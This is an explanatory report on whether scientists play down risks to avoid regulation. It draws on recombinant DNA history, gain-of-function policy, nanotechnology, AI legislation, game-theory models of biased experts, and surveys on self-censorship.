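# Do scientists soften public risk statements to keep their field free of regulation?

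## The question and the four research fields it is asked of

Scientists who develop a new technology are usually the first to see how it could do harm, and for some years they may be almost the only people able to judge how likely that harm is. Legislators, funding agencies and journalists rely on them to describe the danger. The same scientists also bear much of the burden of any rules that follow, because they must stop experiments or wait months for permission to begin them.

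Outside advice on a field's risks is hard to find. Participants at a 1973 conference asked Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, to look into the hazards of joining genes from different species. Handler turned for advice to Paul Berg, a biochemist whose own experiments had set off some of the first alarm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Biologists are still asked to assess their own work. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), those who apply for federal money must first decide whether their project counts as dangerous and attest to the answer in writing.

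### The claim

This arrangement raises the suspicion that the prospect of regulation causes researchers to describe hazards as smaller than they believe them to be. Here, a risk statement is anything a researcher says or publishes about how likely or how bad the harm from a line of research is. Softening means making a public risk statement less alarming than the speaker's own belief. The crudest way to do this is to give an outright false assurance, but a researcher can also leave out a finding, pick a milder word, or say nothing.

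A statement is softened if it presents the risk as lower than the speaker believes it to be, whatever the real risk is. Suppose a virologist privately puts the yearly chance of a laboratory escape at 1 in 100 but tells a committee that it is 1 in 1,000. The virologist has softened the risk even if the real chance turns out to be 1 in 10,000. In that case, the committee was only lucky to hear a figure closer to the truth than the virologist's private estimate.

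The claim also includes a cause, the wish to avoid regulation. People play down dangers for other reasons too, such as to avoid frightening a laboratory's neighbours or to keep a dangerous method away from someone who might use it. The claim holds in a particular case only if the researcher would have described the risk as more serious if no regulation had been in prospect. The prospect of regulation might also lead researchers to sincerely believe that a risk is lower than it is. The claim doesn't cover this case, because they are reporting what they believe, but such a motivated belief, one shaped by the believer's wishes, can mislead a listener as badly as softening does.

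Three other things can look like softening, and the most common is error. In 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Within a few years, according to the National Library of Medicine, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. The early warnings overstated the danger, but that isn't evidence that the scientists who gave them were insincere. Likewise, a reassurance that later proves false should not be treated as insincere without evidence of what the speaker believed at the time.

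Payment by industry is a separate motive from fear of regulation. A company may want its consultants to play down a hazard to protect its sales or its position in a lawsuit, even when no new law is expected, and a scientist who has never taken company money may still fear a new law. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the 1970s. Industry money therefore explains little of what those researchers said, at least before the first biotechnology companies appeared later in the decade. The two motives are hardest to separate in AI, because many leading researchers work for the companies that the new laws cover and often own shares in them.

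A researcher can also think a hazard is serious but oppose a proposed rule on its merits. When the US government announced its 2026 policy on risky biology, even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Other specialists argued that the restrictions would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported. Someone could make either complaint while believing, and saying, that the danger is high. In practice, though, the easiest way to argue against a rule is to argue that the risk is small, so honest opposition can lead researchers to soften their risk statements.

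### The four fields

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in the laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues gave the bacterium *E. coli* a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, and the gene worked. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, biologists feared that a harmless microbe might acquire drug resistance, a toxin or a cancer-causing gene, infect laboratory workers and spread. Researchers declared a pause in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to settle the terms for ending it. In July 1976 NIH issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, meaning the physical and biological barriers that keep an organism inside the laboratory. The strictest physical level required airlocks and a shower on the way out. One grade of biological containment relied on bacteria so weakened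 that about one in 100 million would survive outside. Throughout these years federal, state and local politicians proposed laws, but no federal bill passed.

The NIH guidelines have been amended many times but still govern the field in late 2026. They require each institution to register a biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews experiments. The committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project. A table from NIH (2026) compares these requirements with a proposed replacement, which would cover naturally occurring human pathogens as well as engineered organisms and would loosen review for several kinds of low-risk work. The comment period for the draft closed on October 19. NIH was still considering the draft in November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules.

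Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. In the policy debate, the phrase means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily or infect a new species. Virologists alter viruses in this way to try to predict how they will evolve and to design vaccines, as explained in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The feared harm is a pandemic, started by a laboratory accident or by someone who copies a published method. The dispute became public in late 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on research that others could misuse,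 whether journals should print the details.

Federal oversight policies followed in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The July 2026 policy replaces all four and bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. In November, projects that might fall under the ban were still on hold while researchers waited for NIH's detailed requirements.

Nanotechnology means designing and making materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave in unusual ways. It became a large public research programme around 2000, when the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). The popular fear was of "nanobots", tiny machines that might copy themselves out of control. Toxicologists worried more about ordinary exposure to particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs or build up in soil and water. NNI's *Public and Researchers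 Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) summarises a 2007 survey in which nanobots ranked as the lowest risk, though about one in twenty of the researchers still considered them a risk.

Nanotechnology, unlike the other three fields, had no single defining legislative fight. From the early 2000s, campaigners called for a moratorium, and governments debated whether existing chemicals law already covered the new materials. Regulators mostly adapted that law. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring companies to report what they knew about certain nanoscale chemicals. Since 2020 the European Union has required firms registering a chemical to supply separate information on its nanoscale forms.

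The AI research considered here builds general-purpose systems by training them on very large amounts of data. The most capable of these are called frontier models. The feared harms include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and, in the extreme case, systems that humans can no longer control. Lawmakers began to write binding rules in earnest in the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed some of them, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. Rules for one large group of "high-risk" systems, those for uses listed in the Act, now begin on December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

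American law is still patchy. California's statute took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a statute, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers, according to the accounting firm KPMG. All three states require developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, California's statute covers catastrophes, with a threshold of about 50 people injured or $1 billion in damage, and places heavier duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

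There is no comparable federal statute. A Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden the state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By December members of Congress were looking to the session that opens in January 2027 (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). AI researchers therefore still face possible regulation, whereas the threat of it has passed for recombinant DNA research.

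### The forms regulation takes

"Regulation" covers several quite different burdens, and a researcher who would fight one may welcome another.

A statute binds everyone it covers, whoever pays for the work, and the state can punish a breach. It is the only one of the usual instruments that reaches a private laboratory with no government money. According to a footnote in the July 2026 biology policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Statutes are also slow to change. The NIH guidelines of 1976 could be amended as evidence came in, while a definition fixed in a statute may outlast the science behind it by decades. That gives researchers a reason to resist a statute even when they accept every precaution in it. And because legislators decide in public, reassurances from researchers at a hearing or in a newspaper can affect the result.

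A funding condition binds only those who take the money, but the NIH guidelines also cover privately funded recombinant DNA projects if the host institution receives NIH support for such work, as NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* specifies. The penalty is the loss of grants, which would force most university laboratories to close. Under such conditions, the most important risk statement is often in an application form and concerns whether an experiment belongs in a restricted category. The July 2026 policy defines that category partly by what scientists with relevant expertise would expect to happen. Researchers who want to avoid the restriction therefore have less need to call their whole field safe, because they need only describe one experiment in a way that places it outside the category.

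A publication restriction allows an experiment but limits what the scientists may tell others about it. It can come after they have finished the work and spent the money but before they have received credit, so it threatens their careers more directly than it threatens the research. Their natural response is to say that the details are harmless or already known. Governments have mostly left decisions about publication to journals, and the 2026 policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review for certain manuscripts. The state AI laws, by contrast, require companies to publish accounts of their own risks, which gives company lawyers an interest in the wording.

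Breaking a voluntary guideline carries no penalty. NIH's draft replacement for its recombinant DNA rules, for example, only encourages organisations outside its reach to follow the same principles (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Researchers often write such guidelines themselves. Rules that a research community or its funders write and apply in place of a law are usually called self-regulation. The boundary between self-regulation and government regulation is blurry, because the research community policed recombinant DNA after 1976 through NIH committees, and NIH could withhold grants. Proposing voluntary rules also puts conflicting pressures on what scientists say. They have to admit some danger to justify the rules, but if a legislature then takes an interest, they have to argue that the danger is small enough for voluntary rules to handle.

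## How fear of regulation could change what a scientist says, and how to tell

A researcher who wants to avoid regulation can make a hazard sound smaller in several ways. Some leave documents behind and others leave almost no evidence, so the cases historians can prove are probably not typical.

### Routes from incentive to statement

A microbiologist who thinks an engineered bacterium could survive outside the laboratory might falsely assure a city council that it could not. To show this, an outsider needs a letter, email or note in which the microbiologist admitted that it could. Such a document establishes a private-public gap, a documented difference between what a person says about a hazard in private and in public at about the same time. Because one leaked letter can end a career, a scientist has good reason to find another way to play down a risk.

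Omitting a result is safer than lying about it because every published sentence can still be true. A researcher might report nine reassuring tests and leave out a worrying tenth. To detect this, one would compare the published account with what the researcher already had in a notebook, a draft or an unpublished data set. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes economic models in which experts can withhold information but not lie from those in which they can say anything. If experts can only withhold, a listener who knows that the tenth test took place should treat silence about its result as bad news, so omission works best when nobody outside the laboratory knows about the test.

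Softened wording is even harder to detect. "Low" and "remote" have no agreed numerical value, so a scientist who privately puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 50 can call it low without saying anything that can be proved false. Drafts may show when "likely" became "possible" and who changed it. If many researchers soften their wording, the vocabulary of a whole field may shift within months of a threat of regulation.

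Scientists can also decline an interview or choose not to sign a petition. Unless they explain why, no record shows whether they were afraid or just not interested, and fear may also keep them from explaining. *Trump's 'fear factor'*, a report on American scientists who stayed silent while the government cancelled grants, quotes a prominent health researcher who described the fear but would not be named.

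Comparing a researcher's private letters with their public testimony won't reveal motivated belief, because the researcher is equally calm in both. It might show in uneven treatment of evidence. The researcher accepts a reassuring experiment at once but finds fault with an alarming one of the same quality, or grows calmer when no new evidence has come in. Some evidence suggests that scientists judge this way. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies in which peer reviewers rated research more favourably when it agreed with their existing beliefs. It also cited an analysis in which 96% of the statistical errors in a set of papers favoured the authors' hypotheses. These studies concerned politics and the scientists' favoured theories, not hazards that might lead to regulation, though a scientist whose laboratory might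 close has at least as much reason to want a particular answer.

Finally, a field can sound calmer than its members are because of who speaks, signs or is invited. If a committee chair invites only the less worried half of a profession, every witness will offer sincere reassurance. Detecting this selection effect requires comparing the people who speak with those who don't, usually through an anonymous survey.

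Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, ran a survey of this kind on a different subject. They first interviewed 41 scholars to compile a list of ten taboo research conclusions in psychology, mostly about race and sex. They then asked 4,603 professors how sure they were that each conclusion was true or false, and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting such as a conference. Among the 470 who answered, those more confident that the taboo conclusions were true censored themselves more. Anyone who judged the field by what professors said at conferences would therefore have overestimated how many rejected those conclusions. Tenure made no difference to self-censorship or fear of the consequences. Only about one in ten professors replied, so their answers may not represent the field.

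### What a listener can learn from a biased expert

An official who knows that a scientist would like the risk to look smaller than it is might ignore everything the scientist says, or might add a bit to each estimate to correct for the bias. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when both parties think this through. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

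*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the standard example, in which the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be too high. The example can be reversed to fit a scientist who wants an official's estimate of a risk to be too low. In this version, the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the scientist knows its exact value. The official wants an estimate equal to the true risk, while the scientist wants one that is lower by an amount b. Each loses the square of the difference between the official's estimate and the one they wanted.

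Suppose b is 0.1, meaning the scientist wants the official to believe the risk is 0.1 lower than it is. Honest reporting can't last, because if the official believed every figure, a scientist who knew the risk was 0.6 would say 0.5. Knowing this, the official would add 0.1 back. The scientist would then say 0.4, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Vague words do better. Suppose the scientist says "low" whenever the risk is below some cutoff t and "high" whenever it is above. On hearing "low", the official's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. For the cutoff to hold, a scientist who knows that the risk is exactly t must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise those just on one side of the cutoff would switch. That scientist wants the official to believe t − b, so t − b must lie halfway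 between the two estimates:

t − b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

This gives t = 1/2 + 2b, which is 0.7 when b is 0.1. An official who hears "low" estimates the risk at 0.35, and one who hears "high" estimates it at 0.85. A scientist who knows the risk is 0.7 would like the official to believe it is 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both estimates.

A third word, such as "medium", would need a second cutoff. Applying the same condition at both cutoffs makes each range 4b narrower than the one below it. The three ranges must add up to 1, so the top one has a width of 1/3 − 4b, which is positive only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. A b of 0.1 is too large for a third word, which leaves only "low" and "high". As b grows, the cutoff between "low" and "high" rises, reaching 1 at b = 0.25. "High" then covers nothing, so the scientist says "low" whatever the risk and the official learns nothing.

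An official learns more from "high" than from "low", because "high" narrows the risk to a range of 0.3, whereas "low" leaves a range of 0.7 that includes some quite serious risks. A warning should therefore be more informative than a reassurance if the speaker would rather not have given the warning. An official who hears "low" and estimates the risk at 0.35 will be correct on average, but the scientist's bias leaves the official with less detail about the risk.

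Being limited to two words also hurts the scientist. With two words, the official's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the scientist said nothing. The scientist's average loss is that error plus b squared, or about 0.041. If the official could rely on exact and honest figures, the scientist's loss would be 0.01. The scientist would therefore gain from a binding promise to tell the truth, but can't make one in this model.

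All of this depends on assumptions that real cases often break. In the model, the scientist knows the risk exactly, but most hazards in a new field are uncertain to everyone. The model also has only one speaker, one listener and one number to argue about, and the official knows how large the bias is. A newspaper reader may not know that there is any bias, and if the reader takes the figures at face value, the scientist can subtract 0.1 and be believed. An official who thinks the bias is 0.25 when it is really 0.1 will ignore warnings that deserved attention. The scientist in the model also wants only a modest understatement. If a speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is, such as a vote against a bill, Wolitzky notes that the speaker can say nothing credible in the simplest case, where the decision is yes or no.

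Changing the assumptions can also help the listener. If two experts both know the risk, the official can threaten to respond to any disagreement with a policy both would hate, perhaps a total ban. Each expert then has reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky presents this as an illustration and does not claim it is realistic. It would fail if the experts agreed on their story beforehand, as colleagues in a small field easily could. A more practical lesson comes from a model of a seller with two goods. The seller wants to sell something but doesn't mind which, so a buyer can believe the seller about which is better. Similarly, a virologist who would like every experiment to look safe may still be a good guide to which of two experiments is more dangerous, if he or she has no stake in either.

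### Why the same fear can produce warnings

Fear of regulation can also make scientists sound more worried. Suppose a field's true risk is 0.1. If legislators think its scientists are too biased to believe, they will assume the average risk of 0.5 and may regulate the field accordingly. Scientists in the safest fields therefore lose the most by looking self-serving, so they have reason to admit the hazards that exist, invite outside reviewers and write strict rules for themselves.

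Whether denying a hazard helps scientists avoid regulation also depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose researchers put the chance of a law at 30% if they admit the hazard and police it themselves. If they deny it, they put the chance at 20% if the hazard stays hidden and 80% if an accident or a leaked memo reveals it. Denial then makes a law less likely only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. These figures are invented, but the leaders of a threatened field might well make this kind of comparison.

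A field's leaders and its ordinary members may differ on how openly to describe risks, because the whole field gets credit for candour while the person running a particular experiment bears the delay to it. A senior biologist might warn Congress about a class of experiments while a junior colleague states on a form that one of them is harmless.

Counting calm and alarmed statements won't settle whether regulation affected what scientists said, because a warning made while a law is pending may be as strategic as a reassurance.

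### Other reasons to sound calm

The most important rival explanation is that new evidence changed the scientist's mind. Experiments often show that an early fear was exaggerated, and a researcher who kept repeating it after that would mislead the public. If the scientist did learn something, they should be able to point to a result that came before the change of tone and also convinced people with nothing to lose from regulation. Even then, a researcher with a stake in the answer may claim more than a sound result supports.

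Scientists may also sound calm because their profession rewards it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", demanding stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what later happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. They also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011.

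Their clearest example is the IPCC's 2007 forecast of a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Scientists had recently seen parts of the Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC could not model this well, so it left any future acceleration of ice flow out of its figures and said so in a caveat. Soon afterwards, several scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Some IPCC authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time, and they may be right.

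Brysse and colleagues rely on interviews for evidence that forecasters privately expected worse than they published, because a forecast that turns out too low doesn't show this by itself. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the ones in the IPCC's report. He compared the danger of warning too often to crying wolf. NASA had run into this problem in 1992, when its scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic.

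Attacks of that kind could be enough to explain the caution, but Brysse and colleagues think it has other causes too. The IPCC draws its authors from many countries, including ones where climate scientists faced little hostility. Geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, and nobody proposed to regulate anything because of it. However, the sample of forecasts is small, and one of them, from the first IPCC report, predicted more warming than occurred.

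Climate researchers seem to have understated the danger of climate change even though they had little to fear from laws on carbon emissions, which fall mainly on industry and consumers. This suggests that scientists may understate risks for other reasons, so pending regulation alone doesn't show that virologists or AI researchers sound calm because they fear it.

Professional caution can also work against the calmer result. *Communicating science in public controversies* reports a survey that asked 123 German climate scientists how willing they would be to publish one of two versions of an invented finding. Worries about misinterpretation made them more reluctant to publish the finding when it implied slow climate change than when it implied fast change. This result is compatible with the earlier one if researchers dislike both predicting a catastrophe and giving an argument to people who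 deny the problem.

Fear of controversy or harassment is another possible reason, and there is direct testimony about it. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied American researchers involved in a political dispute over NIH grants. In July 2003 a congressman proposed cancelling five grants, four of them for work on sexual behaviour, and the proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. NIH reviewed and defended all of the grants, and no one lost funding.

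Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then surveyed everyone involved, receiving replies from 82 of 162. Of those who replied, 51% said they had since removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended these changes in wording. Another 7% recast their studies to look less sensitive, and 17% dropped studies or let them lapse. Four people changed jobs or left the country. The survey had no comparison group, and the researchers most affected by the affair may have been more likely to reply. Still, the study shows that a threat can change what researchers write for years even if it is never carried out.

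Newer surveys found the same behaviour on a larger scale after the US government began cancelling grants in 2025 over subjects it disapproved of. SciOPS, a survey panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, found that 55% of respondents had edited keywords in their research proposals. Two of the survey's researchers add in The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* that 43% of the 280 respondents had told students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic. Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of 760 political scientists said they had refrained from certain activities.

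State laws seem to have a similar effect. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, based on 4,003 survey replies from late 2025, reports that one in five researchers had avoided some topic because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29% in states that restrict how academics may treat subjects such as race and gender. Only about 3% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The difference between states is more informative, although researchers who resent such a law may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

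These people hid topics from hostile politicians because they feared losing a grant or becoming a target. None of them were playing down a danger, but their behaviour shows that scientists will change their wording, leave things out or keep quiet under pressure, which makes it plausible that some would soften statements about risk. It also means that a virologist who avoids the press during a public row may fear abuse rather than regulation.

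A scientist may also withhold something to protect other people. In a 2023 article on censorship, Clark and colleagues argue that scientists who suppress research often mean to protect vulnerable groups or the colleague whose work is at issue. Of 64 cases since 2000 in which scholars targeted a fellow scholar over research, nearly all involved a concern about harm. Clark and colleagues base their argument on existing studies, and they also give self-protection as a motive. In one national survey of university teachers that they cite, 34% had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial research, and 25% were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Most of their examples concern race and sex, but they accept that it may be reasonable to weigh the harm before publishing work that could contribute to a pandemic or a nuclear war. A biologist could leave out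 a dangerous method for that reason without understating the hazard.

### Five tests

To separate these explanations, the cases in this report are judged by five kinds of evidence.

We can compare the timing of scientists' statements with the timing of regulation. If researchers sound calmer in the weeks before a vote and worry openly again once the bill has died, the bill probably influenced what they said. In *Science under Threat*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) ran a strong version of this test on economists. In February 2025, US agencies began to penalise the use of certain words, including "diversity" and "climate change". The three economists collected 14,412 working papers from 2020 to 2025 and compared universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder, with those that rely on it less.

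Before 2025, the two groups of universities had followed parallel trends. Afterwards, the chance that an abstract used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the NSF-dependent universities relative to the others. The drop remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that acknowledged NSF money, and they found no similar drop in papers on economic inequality. When they followed individual authors over time, the estimate was smaller, at 4.6 points, and less certain. Their method can't be used to measure how much economists had censored themselves before 2025. Historical cases rarely allow such precise estimates, because there are only a few statements to put dates on and because a bill and a new experiment often arrive around the same time. Where possible, it helps to compare scientists the bill would have covered with those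 it would not.

Private letters and emails from the time are the best evidence of what a speaker believed. They are better evidence than later recollections such as Shanklin's, which people can reshape in hindsight. But private messages don't always show what someone believes. People exaggerate to friends, flatter allies and think aloud, and whoever releases a set of emails may have picked the most damaging ones. A speaker may also have honestly resolved a private doubt before making a public statement.

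Investigators can test the learning explanation by checking what new data the scientist could have known about at each date, and whether those data were strong enough to justify the change of mind. A large change after a small experiment suggests motivated belief or softening. If independent critics changed their views just as much, the scientist probably learned something.

Comparing what the same scientist told different audiences in the same period holds the scientist's beliefs roughly constant. If a researcher calls a hazard serious in a grant application and negligible at a legislative hearing, the difference needs an explanation. The comparison is fair only if both statements answer the same question. "Could this happen?" and "Is this likely to happen?" can have different honest answers, and specialists often use a word such as "risk" more narrowly than a legislator would.

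A stated motive is the most direct evidence of why a scientist softened a statement. Timing and private records can show that a scientist said less than he or she believed, but usually not why, whereas Kempner's respondents explained why they deleted their words. Few people write down that they are playing down a danger to stop a law. Those who do may be speaking only for themselves, or may be urging colleagues who had other reasons to keep quiet, so a memo that recommends reassurance is stronger evidence about its author than about the field.

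## Voluntary moratoria as an alternative to law

In a voluntary moratorium, researchers declare a pause in some kind of work, and the pause has no legal force. They are warning the public that their own experiments might be dangerous, which looks like the opposite of softening. But they may also hope that the pause will persuade legislators not to regulate them, and they choose which dangers it is meant to address.

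### The warnings of 1973 and 1974

The recombinant DNA pause grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg gave up. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and decided that autumn to postpone that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of NIH from 1975 to 1981. The delay became indefinite in spring 1972, when one of Berg's co-workers left to start a laboratory in Michigan. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised Berg against the experiment, recalled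 that they thought the chance of harm was small but couldn't argue that it was zero.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly meeting in New Hampshire, about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different sources. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who had not yet gone home voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study committee. They also agreed to publish the request.

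The wording of that request became milder before publication. In a draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some of the hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. A colleague who saw the draft objected that nobody could know whether they were. In the version published in *Science* that September, Singer and Söll wrote only that some might prove hazardous, and added that the experiments might help solve health problems. This would be softening if they believed the stronger version, but there was so little evidence that "might" was probably more accurate.

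Later that year, Boyer and Stanley Cohen removed a warning from a draft paper on frog DNA. It said that biologists should carefully consider the potential hazards of such experiments, and a reviewer had called it "ridiculous" because Boyer and Cohen had no information about any danger. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which collects participants' recollections and historians' accounts, describes the episode. It resembles the professional caution that Brysse and colleagues found among climate scientists, since the reviewer's complaint was about evidence, not a law.

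The Academy asked Berg to lead the study, and he met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists were by then writing to Stanford for the materials to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg's group had planned to call a conference for the following February but decided this would be too late. Berg said the same in private that June, when he was worried that someone was about to put herpes DNA into *E. coli*.

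In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. For a third type, which would put animal DNA into bacteria, the eleven signatories asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully, although animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

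Baltimore later said they had gone easy on the third type because the arguments about it were vaguer, and the group thought scientists would be less likely to accept the letter if it took a strong line there. Scientists rarely state a motive for milder wording, but Baltimore wanted to win over the biologists who would have to stop their experiments, not legislators. Richard Roblin, another signatory, recalled a different reason, that warnings should reflect what scientists knew and not what they didn't know. The group had some idea how a tumour virus might behave in a bacterium but almost none about how unidentified pieces of animal DNA might.

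The pause interrupted the work of the people who called for it. Baltimore set aside polio research that used the new technique, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Researchers everywhere seem to have complied, including many who thought the letter was a mistake. But not everyone signed out of concern about safety. Cohen had been left out of the April meeting and feared that the group's recommendations would single out his own research on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange. He threatened to write a rival letter, and Berg then invited him to sign.

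Fear of a law is a weak explanation for the 1974 letter. Congress was not considering any bill on recombinant DNA, and the letter made one more likely by drawing attention to the subject. Biologists knew the government could stop research, because it banned federally funded fetal research that same year. But the scientists acted when a particular set of experiments was about to begin, which fits their stated reason.

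If the scientists' private and public views differed, they were probably less worried in private than in public. Berg told Grace four decades later that the committee had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", although none of its members could say that the risk was zero. By then researchers had done an enormous number of such experiments without a known accident, which may have coloured Berg's memory. But his account agrees with what Baltimore said much earlier about Berg's original experiment. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still sincerely ask for a pause, so the letter wasn't necessarily an exaggeration.

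### Who came to Asilomar and what they agreed

Participants at the Asilomar conference of February 1975 had to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that invitations went to people the session chairs had picked, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The reporters agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

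Most of the scientists therefore had something to gain from a decision to resume. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* is one of the main histories of the dispute, complained that few people came from the health sciences and nobody represented environmental interests. One participant, Ephraim Anderson, thought this selection made the meeting too worried rather than too calm. Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, called the scientists "a bunch of innocents abroad" who were worrying about hazards that nobody knew to exist. He and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When he asked the members of one panel who among them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. A meeting with more specialists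 in infectious disease might have been less worried.

The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
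| Low | New organisms that should not be noticeably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

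Some experiments were to be postponed because no existing laboratory could make them safe enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

In 1974, Berg's group had asked scientists not to put animal virus DNA into bacteria. The 1975 Asilomar conference allowed these experiments, but under stricter conditions than most of the virologists first wanted. On the second day, all but one member of the virus panel recommended relying on the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for work with tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented, wanting researchers to wait for safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, the whole panel endorsed biological as well as physical containment. The final statement required scientists to use bacteria shown to grow poorly outside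 the laboratory.

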